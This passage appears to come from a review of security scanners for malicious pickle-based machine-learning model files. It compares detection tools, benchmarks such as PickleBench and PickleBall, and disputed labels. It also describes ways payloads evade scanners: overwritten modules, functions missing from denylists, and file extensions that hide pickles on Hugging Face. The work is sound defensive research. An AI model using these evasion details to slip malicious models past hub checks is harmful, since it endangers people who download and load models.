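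Weights-only mode caught all the PyPI and external-module files because it refuses every unlisted name. It caught only 39 of the overwritten-module files, because the way the program had inserted the payload happened to clash with the format of those models and break another of the loader's rules. After the researchers adjusted the insertion, weights-only mode caught none.

The mode refused 54 of the benign models (1.8%), which is surprisingly few compared with other tests. It refused 95 (37.7%) of the 252 benign models that Kellas and colleagues assembled. All 95 came from four of the set's 16 libraries: flair, PyAnnote (for audio) and two generations of the YOLO image-recognition software. PickleBench contains only text-generation models, and the researchers had removed those with suspicious imports. The 1.8% is therefore a reasonable estimate for popular language models but probably much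 too low for the hub as a whole.

ModelTracer had the best balance of errors, with a recall of 89% and no false alarms. It has a similar weakness to the static scanners because it checks a model's system calls (its requests to the operating system) against a denylist. Pradhan and colleagues found that it missed payloads that only read and printed information, since reading and writing are not on that list.

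ModelTracer's result also depends on what was installed on the test machine, because the payloads work only if the required package or code file is present. In the overwritten-module attack, an approved name would refer to the genuine code on a clean machine, and the payload would not run. A hub that analysed these models in a fresh environment could therefore expect to see the attack only after installing whatever the attacker told users to install.

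### The 63% evasion rate

Pradhan and colleagues report a 63% evasion rate for the overwritten-module attack, pooled across five tools. Each tool examined 1,000 files, for a total of 5,000 tests, and the tools raised 0 + 0 + 1,000 + 39 + 821 = 1,860 alarms. The detection rate is therefore 37.2%, and the evasion rate is 62.8%.

The risk to anyone using just one of these tools is very different from that average. PickleScan and ModelScan missed every file, while ModelTracer missed 17.9%. The average also depends heavily on which tools are included, even though the attack is the same. Fickling made more than half of the detections, but it also flagged nearly every clean model. Without Fickling, the evasion rate rises to 78.5%. Without ModelScan, whose denylist is much like PickleScan's, it falls to 53.5%.

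### Is it the scanner's fault?

The overwritten-module attack is the hardest of the three to detect, but it needs the most help from the victim, who has to install the attacker's package before loading the model. Python packages can run code when someone installs or imports them, so an attacker who has persuaded a victim to install one may not need a malicious model.

Kellas and colleagues exclude this situation from their threat model, assuming that the attacker controls the pickle but cannot tamper with the library that loads it. This is a sensible limit for a tool that scans files, because a scanner on a hub's server cannot inspect what is installed on a user's computer. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, puts more of the responsibility on users, warning that "running untrusted models is equivalent to running untrusted code".

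In PickleBench's overwritten-module files, the harmful text is inside the model file, as an argument to the approved type. A scanner that examined arguments as well as names could have detected that a type meant for storing data was receiving program code. An attacker also has a reason to split the attack between a package and a model. The package need not contain the final payload, and the model contains no suspicious names, so someone who checks only one of them may see no cause for concern.

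Pradhan and colleagues defend the threat model by arguing that users are accustomed to installing packages for a model. Some repositories list the packages a model needs in a file, usually called `requirements.txt`, and a single command installs them all. PyPI distributes packages but does not audit them, according to its standard notice on pages such as the one for Trail of Bits' Fickling.

The researchers found 31 such requirements files in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, or about 1%. A search for the filename across Hugging Face returned 1,000 results, the most the site will display. Although few popular repositories include the file, an attacker writes the instructions for their own model and needs only some users to follow them. The files are also common enough that a request to install from one would not look very strange. The attack is therefore feasible, but a test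 that begins after the victim has installed the package can't measure how often it would succeed.

The same reasoning applies to the PyPI and external-module attacks, which require users to switch off weights-only mode. Pradhan and colleagues note that Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO, also requires this for harmless models. Users of such models may see nothing unusual in a malicious model's instructions to do the same.

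### Checking the machine as well as the file

To stop the overwritten-module attack, Pradhan and colleagues added an integrity check to weights-only mode. The check examines where Python found the code for each approved standard-library module. These modules belong to Python's own installation, so one found in the folder for third-party packages is probably a replacement. With this check, weights-only mode caught all 3,000 malicious files and still flagged only 54 benign ones.

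This result is excellent, but the test was narrow. All 1,000 overwritten-module files relied on replacing the same standard type, so the test shows only that the check detects the kind of replacement it was written for. An attacker who knows about the check will look for a way around it, and can use the package they already have installed on the victim's machine to try. The check is more useful to a loader than to a hub, because it has to run on the computer where the user will load the model.

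The researchers tried a similar repair on Fickling. They added the functions that PyTorch permits to Fickling's allowlist, which reduced false positives from 2,834 to 2,374. Nearly all of the remaining false positives had the milder label "suspicious". But Fickling now missed all 1,000 overwritten-module files. It had detected them before because it flagged a name that almost every PyTorch model uses. After the researchers added the integrity check, Fickling detected all 1,000 files again.

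After the first change, Fickling still flagged 79% of ordinary models but none of the overwritten-module files. This is puzzling because those files were ordinary models with a payload added, so we would expect most of them to trigger the same alarms. The researchers may have counted "suspicious" as an alarm for benign files but not for malicious ones. Until that is clear, the improvement they report for Fickling is hard to interpret.

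Pradhan and colleagues recommend that hubs scan requirements files for packages with known vulnerabilities and use gadget-finding tools to discover risky packages on PyPI. Scanning requirements files would do little against a package an attacker has just uploaded, since nobody would have reported it yet. Gadget-finding tools could find some packages in advance, but their findings would again be added to a denylist.

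### How PickleBench compares with other test sets

The researchers compared PickleBench with three earlier collections. The first contains real malicious models found by MalHug, a detection system that Zhao, Hou and colleagues ran on a copy of Hugging Face (*Models Are Codes*, 2024). The second is a labelled set of files that Kellas and colleagues included in their paper for testing their loader, PickleBall. The third, the PickleCloak set, consists of files built from the gadgets of Liu and colleagues.

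| Test set | Malicious files | Benign files | Source of the malicious files | How it can grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | 91 | 0 | Found on Hugging Face | By finding more real cases |
| PickleBall | 84 | 252 | 82 found on Hugging Face, 2 built to evade scanners | By finding or building more cases |
| PickleCloak | 57 | 0 | Built from gadgets | By searching more libraries for gadgets |
| PickleBench | 3,000 | 1,000 | Payloads added to popular models | By adding payloads, models or attack types |

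PickleBench is easily the largest and the simplest to extend. Its 1,000 benign files are the clean versions of the infected models, and the scanner test used 3,000 controls in addition to these. Because the full collection takes up more than 2,800 gigabytes and the researchers do not want to distribute thousands of working malicious files, they provide the injection scripts and the list of models so that others can rebuild it.

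The collections of real files show what some attackers have actually done, and a larger test set without such files can't replace that evidence. But the collections are less varied than one might expect from their size. MalHug's 91 models are 76 pickle-type files and 15 Keras models. Some are harmless demonstrations by researchers, and one account uploaded ten of the others.

Pradhan and colleagues also ran their five tools on the earlier collections. They report using 85 files from MalHug in their results but 64 elsewhere in the paper, and they used only two from PickleBall.

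| Tool | MalHug (of 85) | PickleCloak (of 57) | PickleBall (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 84 | 7 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 84 | 0 | 0 (scan failed) |
| Fickling | 85 | 57 | 2 |
| Weights-only mode | 85 | 57 | 2 |
| ModelTracer | 63 | 45 | 1 |

PickleScan and ModelScan caught 99% of the MalHug files and none of the PickleBench files. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers obtained the files. Zhao and colleagues built part of MalHug on ModelScan and Fickling, using them to pick out suspicious models for closer examination. A malicious model that neither tool would flag was unlikely to enter the collection, so ModelScan was bound to do well on it. PickleBench has the opposite bias because its attacks were designed to avoid the names on denylists. The scanners' recall against the whole range of real attackers could be anywhere between these two figures.

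The comparison with PickleBall is the least informative. Pradhan and colleagues describe PickleBench as up to 25.6% more challenging than earlier benchmarks. The figure compares the 37.2% detection rate for overwritten-module files with 50% for PickleBall. But they counted only the two PickleBall files that Kellas and colleagues built to evade scanners, leaving out the 82 real malicious files in that collection. The 50% therefore represents five detections in ten tests, and a single different verdict would change it by ten percentage points. By the same measure, PickleBench's PyPI and external-module files, with detection rates of 58% and 59%, are easier to detect than PickleBall's.

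### What injection buys and what it costs

Adding payloads to ordinary models lets researchers produce as many malicious files as they like and know which files are malicious, both of which are difficult with collections of real malware. They can also measure false alarms on the same kind of model and repeat the test when a scanner changes. The labels of the benign files are less certain, because they are based on the models' popularity and other scanners' verdicts.

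Most of the malicious files are near-copies of one another. About 20 payloads were spread at random over 1,000 models, so each payload appears in roughly 50 files of each attack type. The surrounding model makes little difference to a scanner that looks only at function names. For such a scanner, the 1,000 external-module files all contain the same harmful import, the 1,000 overwritten-module files all contain another, and the PyPI files contain about 20 different ones. PickleScan's score of 0 out of 3,000 files is therefore closer to 0 out of about 22 distinct imports.

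For ModelTracer, the payload's behaviour matters more than the name. If we treat the roughly 60 combinations of attack type and payload (three types with about 20 payloads each) as the real sample, the margin of error on its 89% recall is about eight percentage points either way, compared with one point for 3,000 independent files. Even eight is probably too small, because the three attack types share many of the same payloads. The payloads also aren't a random selection of what attackers use. None of those in the main test tries to delay its action or detect monitoring, though the researchers tried such payloads separately on a few files.

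Pradhan and colleagues checked whether injection itself affects detection by adding payloads from MalHug and PickleCloak to 40 ordinary models each. On average, tools detected 96% of the injected MalHug files, against 94% of the originals, and 50% of the injected PickleCloak files, against 58% of the originals. Pradhan and colleagues take this similarity as evidence that their method generalises. But the averages again hide a large difference between tools, and a tool's score on injected files can differ substantially from its score on the originals. ModelTracer detected 45 of the 57 original PickleCloak files (79%) but only 16 of the 40 injected ones (40%). Some of that drop may be due to the random choice of payloads, or to the conversion to an older version of the pickle format that the injection program required.

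## Comparisons on one labelled dataset

Several research teams have tested their tools on the same collection of pickle files, which Kellas and colleagues assembled to evaluate PickleBall, their own loader. The results are still hard to compare. One tool's recall on these files has ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on who ran it, and the teams don't agree on which files are malicious.

### The files

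The collection has 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones. To find the benign models, Kellas and colleagues looked through the 400 most popular pickle models on Hugging Face whose documentation tells users to load them with a particular library. They chose 16 libraries and gathered models with at least 100 downloads a month for each. A popular model could still be malicious, so they also looked at scanner warnings and investigated unexpected functions.

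The benign half is spread unevenly across libraries, with 76 models for one text-comparison library, 51 for the newer of the two YOLO libraries, and one each for three others. Ten models appear twice, in the same version, because two of the libraries can load them. These duplicates make sense for testing PickleBall, which treats each library separately, but in a test of an ordinary scanner they only count the same file twice.

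Eighty-two of the malicious files came from Hugging Face, where two earlier scanning projects had found them. Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners. One uses functions missing from denylists, and the other reaches a blocked function through a permitted module. Almost all the malicious files had therefore already been caught by some scanner.

The counts vary slightly between papers. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) counts 253 benign files in the public release, while *SafePickle* lists 255 benign and 82 malicious. At least one label is also wrong. Digregorio and colleagues found that a sentiment-analysis model marked as malicious contains no payload, as did Ali and Case. *DITTO* (2026), which presents another pickle scanner, reached the same conclusion after running the file in a sandbox.

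### An allowlist for each library

PyTorch's weights-only mode applies one allowlist to every model, while PickleBall derives a separate allowlist for each library from that library's source code. The program that trained and saved a particular model is rarely public, but the library's definition of the model class is public and shows most of what a benign file will need.

PickleBall's analysis starts with the model class that the library's loading function returns. If that class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and queues the types of that function's arguments. If not, PickleBall permits the class and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It then repeats these steps for each class in the queue until none are left.

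The analysis produces a list of everything a pickle may import and a shorter list of what it may call. Python programs often don't declare the types of their variables, so the analysis has to guess, and it tends to permit too much. For flair, the two lists have 1,186 and 62 entries, although the flair models in the collection used only 34 and 6. Keeping the second list short limits the harm when the first permits an import it shouldn't.

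PickleBall enforces the lists during loading with a modified version of Python's pickle machine. When a file refers to something that is not on the import list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and stops with an error only if something later tries to use it. Developers often leave training records in a model file, although these are not needed after training. Twelve flair models with such records still loaded correctly.

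PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files. It loaded 201 of the 252 benign models, which gave the same output as when loaded normally, and refused the other 51 (20.2%). But 44 of those 51 were YOLO models, most of which refer to the library's classes by inconsistent names that don't match PickleBall's list. PickleBall refused only 7 of the 189 models (3.7%) from the other 14 libraries. The often-quoted refusal rate of one in five therefore depends mainly on how many YOLO models the collection contains.

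The method takes a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and adds almost no delay when loading a model. It is not yet fully automatic. The researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand because their analysis software could not read some of it, and they used the weights-only allowlist for PyTorch's own modules.

PickleBall's perfect blocking record is less surprising than it looks, because these payloads call functions such as `eval` that no library in the test needs. The record also includes the mislabelled sentiment model, which PickleBall blocked because it had no allowlist for the library that made the model. Kellas and colleagues concede that an attacker might build a payload from permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack. *SafePickle* adds that if someone tampers with a library, PickleBall will put the attacker's functions on the allowlist, though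 PickleBall's threat model excludes tampered libraries. A more practical limit is that PickleBall has to know which library a model belongs to before loading it. A user following a model's instructions knows this, but a hub that receives arbitrary files may not have that information.

### Judging a pickle by its mix of instructions

The SafePickle scanner counts how often each of pickle's 68 instructions occurs in a file, instead of checking the file against a list of functions. It converts the counts to proportions and gives these to a classifier trained on labelled examples. For the hello-world pickle, which has five different instructions, each proportion would be 20%. The proportions would be the same if the file called a dangerous function instead of `print`, because the scanner ignores function names.

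This means new gadgets don't affect the scanner. It can work if malicious files differ from real models in overall composition, as a tiny file containing little besides one function call does. A payload inside a real model would be much harder to detect, because adding five instructions to a pickle of 10,000 changes each proportion by at most 0.05 percentage points. SafePickle leaves attacks that manipulate the proportions to future work.

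They trained and tested the scanner on 648 benign and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, which they labelled by converting each pickle to Python code and inspecting it. Their best classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), flagged 87.5% of the malicious files in the test portion and passed 96.9% of the benign ones. They summarise performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

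F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of malicious files flagged, FP the number of benign files flagged, and FN the number of malicious files missed. The reported F1 is 90.0% for the random forest and 62.8% for Fickling, the best of the existing scanners on these files.

The two F1 scores don't seem to be calculated the same way. The random forest's percentages fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 benign files, with 14 detections and 4 false alarms. That gives an F1 of 28/34, or 82.4%, for malicious files. Averaging this with the F1 for benign files, 97.7%, gives the published 90.0%, whereas PickleScan's score in the same table is for malicious files only. When both are scored on malicious files only, SafePickle still beats PickleScan, but by a smaller margin.

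The random forest did much worse on unfamiliar files. When its developers trained it on their own collection and tested it on the PickleBall files, it flagged 93.0% of the malicious files but also 39.2% of the benign ones, compared with 3.1% of the benign files in their own collection. They report an F1 of 81.2% for this test, but those rates and the stated numbers of files give about 59%. PickleScan had an F1 of 86.8% on the same files. Retraining the random forest on part of the PickleBall collection lowered its false-positive rate to about 4%. The classifier had apparently learned what benign files look like in one collection, and a hub would have to keep retraining it as the hub's models changed.

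SafePickle's collection also seems unusually difficult for existing scanners. PickleScan flagged every benign file in it but passed 93% of the benign PickleBall files. Perhaps the collection consists largely of harmless files that name functions on PickleScan's denylist. If so, it is useful for finding false alarms but a poor guide to how many a typical user will see.

The developers also recreated nine of Liu and colleagues' evasive files, most with the pickle inside a compressed or nested container, and SafePickle flagged all nine. They did not put harmless models in the same kinds of container, so the test did not measure false alarms on such files.

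### Seven tools on the PickleBall files

Ali and Case published the widest comparison in November 2026. It covers five static tools and two dynamic ones, DynaHug and their own ModelShield, which both run a model and examine its system calls.

| Tool | Malicious files flagged (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | 62% |
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | 75 | 16 | 82% |
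| PickleScan 1.0.4 | 79 | 16 | 83% |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | 2 | 252 | 1% |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 82 | 91 | 47% |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 | 25% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 100% |

PickleScan has the highest F1 in this table, at 88%. An earlier version found none of the malicious files in Pradhan and colleagues' PickleBench, but most attacks in the PickleBall collection use functions already on PickleScan's denylist.

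Most of the static tools' errors have simple causes. ModelScan and PickleScan raised the same 16 false alarms because they flag a Python function that looks up an object's attributes by name, which ordinary models use all the time. ModelAudit raised many more, partly because it flagged ordinary sets of weights as a known exploit. PickleScan's five misses include functions not on its list, functions reached through allowed modules, and payloads in a pickle nested inside another pickle.

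One of ModelScan's nine misses was a file with more than one `STOP` instruction. ModelScan stopped reading at the first, and Kellas and colleagues point out that the pickle machine would stop there too. The file still counts as a miss, although its hidden payload could run only if another malicious program loaded the file in an unusual way.

ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files, so its recall was only 56%. Ali and Case examined each of the misses:

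| Why ModelShield missed the file | Files |
|---|---|
| Ran, but did nothing that Ali and Case regard as harmful | 23 |
| Needed a package that was missing from the test machine | 5 |
| Targeted Windows, while the test ran on Linux | 4 |
| Crashed, or needed a file that was not there | 4 |
| Wrongly labelled as malicious | 1 |

Most of the 23 files in the first row only printed text. Ali and Case stress that ModelShield flagged all the harmful behaviour it observed. This helps locate the problem, but it wouldn't help a Windows user who trusted the result. To their credit, Ali and Case kept the original labels and counted all 37 files as misses. After they installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught five more files, for a total of 52.

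### Twenty-one files change sides

Digregorio and colleagues used the same collection in June 2026 to test RE-MOAT, a dynamic tool that flags any action not on a short list of those expected while a model loads. They dropped three Windows files because they were testing on Linux, and counted the mislabelled sentiment model as benign. This left 254 benign files and 80 malicious ones.

They then moved another 21 files from malicious to benign. Of these, 18 only evaluate a command to print a message or something similar. Another contains text typical of an exploit but always fails with a syntax error. One compiles harmful code without ever running it, and one tries to run a script that is not in the collection. The researchers published every tool's errors under both sets of labels:

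| Tool | Earlier labels: missed (of 80) | Earlier labels: false alarms (of 254) | New labels: missed (of 59) | New labels: false alarms (of 275) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.7 | 7 | 16 | 5 | 35 |
| ModelTracer | 38 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Weights-only mode | 0 | 96 | 0 | 117 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 52 | 0 | 73 |
| Fickling 0.1.7 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 117 |
| RE-MOAT | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each tool's output was the same under the new labels. The 21 files relabelled as benign were the same 21 that RE-MOAT had missed, so its recall rose from 74% to 100%. PickleBall blocks all 21, so its false alarms rose by 21.

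The relabelling explains only part of the difference between RE-MOAT and ModelShield. RE-MOAT flagged 59 of the files that Kellas and colleagues had labelled malicious, 12 more than ModelShield. Five of the 12 are probably the files with missing packages, because Digregorio and colleagues installed every required package by hand. Another four are probably files that write a harmless text file, such as "YOUAREHACKED.txt". RE-MOAT treats any unexpected write as a violation, while ModelShield looks for sequences of actions that match known kinds of attack.

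In the two papers' headline results, ModelShield misses 37 files and RE-MOAT misses none. By RE-MOAT's labels, ModelShield would have detected 47 of 59 files, a recall of about 80%, or 88% with the missing packages installed. RE-MOAT still does better, but by much less than in the headline results.

Digregorio and colleagues also helped RE-MOAT avoid false alarms by adjusting it so that each library in the collection finished its start-up work before monitoring began, although they did not change the list of expected actions. They ran ModelTracer as released. Its one false alarm was on the mislabelled sentiment model, because a package that the model depends on opened a network socket during start-up. RE-MOAT's preparation filters out this sort of activity. The alarm would have counted as a success in Kellas and colleagues' original results, in which ModelTracer caught 44 of 84 files with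 no false alarms.

### Malicious by capability or by effect

Kellas and colleagues define the attacker's goal as executing arbitrary Python code while the model loads or afterwards, and they treat a file that does this as malicious whatever the code does. By this definition, a file that uses `eval` to print a greeting is a working attack, because its maker could have replaced the greeting with any other code and a benign model has no need to call `eval`.

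This definition suits a loader, which must accept or reject a file before its code runs. It also doesn't depend on the result of one run on one machine. The five files that needed missing packages did nothing on Ali and Case's test machine, but would have attacked a user who had those packages. A payload that waits for a certain date or input would look equally harmless.

Digregorio and colleagues judge whether a file is malicious by its effect on the computer. They argue that printing a message harms nobody, and that `eval` gives an attacker nothing that pickle doesn't already allow. Every pickle can call functions, so the ability to run code cannot by itself separate malicious files from benign ones. Someone has to decide which functions a benign model shouldn't call, and those decisions cause many of the false alarms in the tables above. Judging by effect avoids this problem. It also avoids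 accusing researchers of spreading malware when they publish harmless demonstrations, and avoids counting those demonstrations in estimates of how many attacks a hub contains.

But judging files by their effects also requires a threshold for what counts as malicious, and the two dynamic tools set it differently. Ali and Case list writing "YOUAREHACKED.txt" as non-malicious, whereas RE-MOAT's labels count the same kind of file as malicious. It is hard to see why leaving a text file behind should be an attack when printing the same words is not.

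The case for relabelling is strong for the 18 files that print and weaker for the rest. Digregorio and colleagues say the missing script could have been benign or malicious, yet they count the file that calls it as benign. A hub's operators would surely want to know that somebody had uploaded a file with a broken payload, even though it does no damage.

Defining malicious files by capability is safer for a hub deciding whether to publish a file, because the hub loses almost nothing by rejecting one that calls `eval` only to print a message. Defining them by effect is more informative for counting real attacks. A tester could serve both purposes by reporting results for inert files separately, without having to label them malicious or benign.

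A similar question arises when a loader refuses a benign file. Digregorio and colleagues note that weights-only mode is meant to load only weights, so it is working as designed when it refuses a complete model. The tables count the refusal as a false alarm, which is fair from the perspective of a user who can't open the file, but a refusal doesn't classify the file as malicious.

### The same tool with different scores

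The next table gives each tool's recall followed by its false-positive rate, using the earlier labels for Digregorio and colleagues.

| Tool | Kellas and colleagues | *SafePickle* | Digregorio and colleagues | Ali and Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 100% / 20% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 20% |
| ModelScan | 89% / 6% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 6% | 89% / 6% |
| PickleScan | not tested | 97% / 7% | not tested | 94% / 6% |
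| Fickling | not tested | 88% / 43% | 100% / 38% | 2% / 100% |

Fickling's results vary so much that they can hardly come from the same use of the tool. Ali and Case explain that it could not read PyTorch archives and crashed on unsupported instructions. These failures may account for many of the errors, but they don't explain why Fickling flagged every benign file and also missed 82 malicious ones. If every failed scan had counted as an alarm, it would have caught nearly everything, and if every failed scan had counted as a pass, it would have raised few false alarms. The result is also odd because the same version caught all 15 functions in Ali and Case's evasion test, including the notorious ones that many of the malicious files use.

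Digregorio and colleagues may have run Fickling differently. They describe a feature that attaches it to Python's pickle loader, where it checks a file during loading and stops with an error if it finds something unsafe. In this mode, PyTorch unpacks the archive, and Fickling only has to check the pickle inside. According to Fickling's PyPI page, users can also add their own entries to the allowlist for this mode, which would change the score again. The version is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because the fault that disabled Fickling's separate allowlist check affected both versions.

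Even in the more favourable test, Fickling flagged 38% of the benign files, while Trail of Bits had reported that 99% of clean files passed. The choice of models probably explains much of this gap. Fickling flagged 96 benign files. Weights-only mode refused the same number, almost all of them from four libraries. Both tools would probably reject a smaller share of benign files in a test set with fewer models from those libraries.

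ModelScan scored almost the same in three of the studies, but in *SafePickle* it flagged every file, benign or malicious. *SafePickle* counted any reported issue as a detection. Since the other teams found only 16 false alarms, this rule, or the way *SafePickle* applied it, probably turned minor messages into alarms.

SafePickle's figures for PickleScan have a smaller problem. The reported recall of 97.18% matches 69 detections out of 71 files, but the paper lists 82 malicious files. If the calculation left out the other 11, the true recall could be as low as 84%. *DITTO* openly excludes files from a tool's error rates if the tool failed to scan them, which favours scanners that often crash.

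DynaHug's 336 alarms came instead from a mismatch between its training data and the dataset. DynaHug learns normal system calls from benign models of one type, and the classifier Ali and Case tested was trained on text-generation models. The PickleBall dataset consists mostly of models for other tasks, such as sentence comparison, speech recognition and object detection, so DynaHug treated every model as abnormal. Because its false-positive rate was also 100%, its 100% recall is not evidence that it can distinguish malicious models from benign ones.

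This shows that nobody should use the text-generation classifier on arbitrary models, but not how well DynaHug would do with a classifier trained for each task, as its developers intended. The test may also have been faulty, because in a separate experiment Ali and Case found that DynaHug gave every file, including a benign PyTorch model, the same confidence score.

### Old attacks in a small collection

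Digregorio and colleagues observe that the malicious files have been available for some time and use well-known techniques, so the developers of denylists and allowlists have had time to respond. The scanners did worse on newer files. Of 41 malicious models that ModelShield found in uploads from the spring of 2026, ModelScan caught 29% and PickleScan 56%, compared with 89% and 94% on this dataset. Part of the drop may be because ModelShield chose the 41 models, but both tests used the same versions of the two scanners.

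The way the files were collected also limits what the dataset can show. An attack that no scanner could recognise was very unlikely to be included. Every file is a pickle, so there are no attacks that use TensorFlow's own operations or Keras layers. Because the files are public, a developer can keep adjusting a tool until it classifies all of them correctly, without learning whether it would work on new files.

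The dataset has only 84 malicious files, so each one changes recall by 1.2 percentage points, and how 21 of them are treated can decide which tool ranks first. The 252 benign files are also a small sample for a hub's purposes, because a tool that raises no false alarms on them could still have an actual false-positive rate of about 1%.

Larger benchmarks can have these limits too. *DITTO* uses a set of 1,051 models that includes the PickleBall collection. This set is also called PickleBench, but it is unrelated to the one built by Pradhan and colleagues. It has 92 malicious files, and if it includes all 83 correctly labelled malicious files from the PickleBall collection, only nine come from elsewhere.

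## Test uploads and real incidents on public hubs

Researchers who test scanners on a fixed collection of files choose the scanner versions and settings themselves, but on a live hub, the operator and its partners choose them. Some of the scanners on hubs are also closed-source commercial services. A few researchers have uploaded malicious models to see how these scanners respond. Attackers have also uploaded malicious models, and some of those cases are well documented.

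### What the hubs run

Hugging Face scans a repository's files with ClamAV, a general antivirus program, each time someone changes the repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. ClamAV did not originally cover pickle exploits, so Hugging Face added a separate scan of pickle imports. Cisco has since announced that it will scan every public file on the hub with an updated ClamAV engine that also looks for threats specific to AI models.

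Three outside services add their own scan results. Protect AI has scanned the hub's models since October 2024, according to its update *4M Models Scanned*. Its scanner, Guardian, covers pickle, Keras and other formats. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file for signs of malicious use, which Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page describes as a way to reduce false alarms. VirusTotal runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, and its results have appeared on the hub's file pages since October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025).

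These five verdicts are less independent than they look. VirusTotal announced that it was adding support for PickleScan, which already supplies one of the hub's other verdicts, and ModelScan, which comes from the company behind Guardian.

If any file in a repository looks unsafe, the hub shows users a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge does not mean the file is safe.

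Other hubs publish much less about their checks. Digregorio and colleagues found no documented scanning at Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub or PyTorch Hub. Kaggle relies partly on the isolation of its online notebooks, which protects people who run a model there but not those who download it. PyTorch Hub fetches a repository from GitHub and runs the code that loads the model. Pradhan and colleagues report that OpenCSG, another hub, uses a closed-source scanner called Gentel. Hubs may run checks they don't describe publicly, but nearly all the published evidence on hub scanning comes from Hugging Face.

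### Testing a closed scanner

Anyone can run PickleScan or ModelScan locally, but outsiders can test the hub's closed scanners only by uploading a file and reading the result. This puts a working malicious model on a public site, where strangers can download it. Digregorio and colleagues first got explicit permission from Hugging Face, and Pradhan and colleagues gave their uploads names that warn people not to download them.

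Tests that upload files to public hubs usually cover only a few files. Digregorio and colleagues report verdicts on 11, and Pradhan and colleagues compare four. The tester can't choose the scanner's version or repeat the test later under the same conditions. Uploading a file also reveals the attack to the scanner's developers, so a second test of the same file may measure how quickly they responded to the first.

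### Published exploits for Keras and Skops

For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded exploits for the six flaws they had discovered. Three were in Keras, and three were in Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as a safer way to save scikit-learn models. They uploaded the exploits undisguised, several weeks after the flaws became public. Each exploit opened a command shell.

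The researchers also uploaded ordinary Keras models for comparison, some with a Lambda layer, which can hold Python code, and some without. In one model the Lambda layer did nothing, and in another it opened a shell. They saved each model in both the older HDF5 format and the newer `.keras` format. The malicious HDF5 model was also the exploit for the third Keras flaw, in which Keras silently ignored safe mode for HDF5 files.

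PickleScan returned "not a pickle" for all 11 files, and ClamAV returned "no issue" for all 11. The other verdicts varied:

| File | Malicious? | Protect AI | JFrog | Hub's final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras: function passed off as a layer | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras: file that switches safe mode off | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras: malicious Lambda layer, HDF5 | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
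| Keras: malicious Lambda layer, `.keras` | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops: first validation flaw | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops: second validation flaw | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops: pickle with a Skops extension | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras: harmless Lambda layer, HDF5 | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras: harmless Lambda layer, `.keras` | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
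| Keras: no Lambda layer, HDF5 | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Keras: no Lambda layer, `.keras` | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The hub's final label is the most severe verdict from any scanner. Four of the seven malicious files were labelled "unsafe" and two "safe", while the seventh never received a label. This rule helped with the first Keras exploit, which only Protect AI caught. It also carried every false alarm into the final label, so the hub labelled both harmless Lambda models unsafe.

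The four files with ordinary Lambda layers are the most informative, because they differ mainly in what the layer does. JFrog's scanner marked all four unsafe. Its report on the harmless ones referred to Lambda layers containing malicious code, although these layers did nothing. In this test, at least, the scanner seems to have flagged the layer's presence without assessing the code inside. JFrog had promoted the scanner as a remedy for such false positives when it announced its partnership with the hub, citing a harmless test pickle that the hub's other scanners had marked unsafe.

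Protect AI did worse on the same four files. It marked both harmless models as suspicious, found no issue in one malicious model, and returned no result for the other. It correctly flagged the exploit that switches off safe mode, but it did so under the same general rule about Lambda layers and did not recognise the attack itself.

Protect AI's clearest success was on the first Keras exploit. After the flaw became public, the company added rules for this kind of threat, and Hugging Face cited the flaw when announcing the rules. This is good evidence that a vendor can respond to a published attack within weeks.

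PickleScan missed the one real pickle because of its file extension. When the researchers uploaded the same file with extensions such as `.pkl`, `.pt` or even `.h5`, the scanner identified it as a malicious pickle, but it did not with `.skops`, `.json` or `.keras`. Security companies had reported the same behaviour in earlier versions of PickleScan.

The two Skops files labelled safe point to a problem with the hub's label as well as its scanners. None of the scanners supported the Skops format, but Protect AI returned "no issue", JFrog returned "not a model", and the hub combined these results into "safe". A label such as "not checked" would have been accurate.

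The wording matters because people rely on it. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 of them (74%) said using a hub with security scanners would make them more comfortable loading a model. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, but a green label on an unexamined file plausibly makes some users less careful than no label would.

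### The ShadowPickle uploads

Pradhan and colleagues compared one model from each of four attack types on Hugging Face. Three types were already known: a malicious pickle placed after a harmless one, a model that makes a library load a malicious pickle, and an attack from Liu and colleagues' study. The fourth was Pradhan and colleagues' own overwritten-module attack, in which the file uses only an approved name.

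The hub's PickleScan and Guardian flagged all three older attacks. ClamAV flagged none of them, and VirusTotal flagged one, which only one of its 77 engines detected. None of the hub's five scanners flagged the overwritten-module model.

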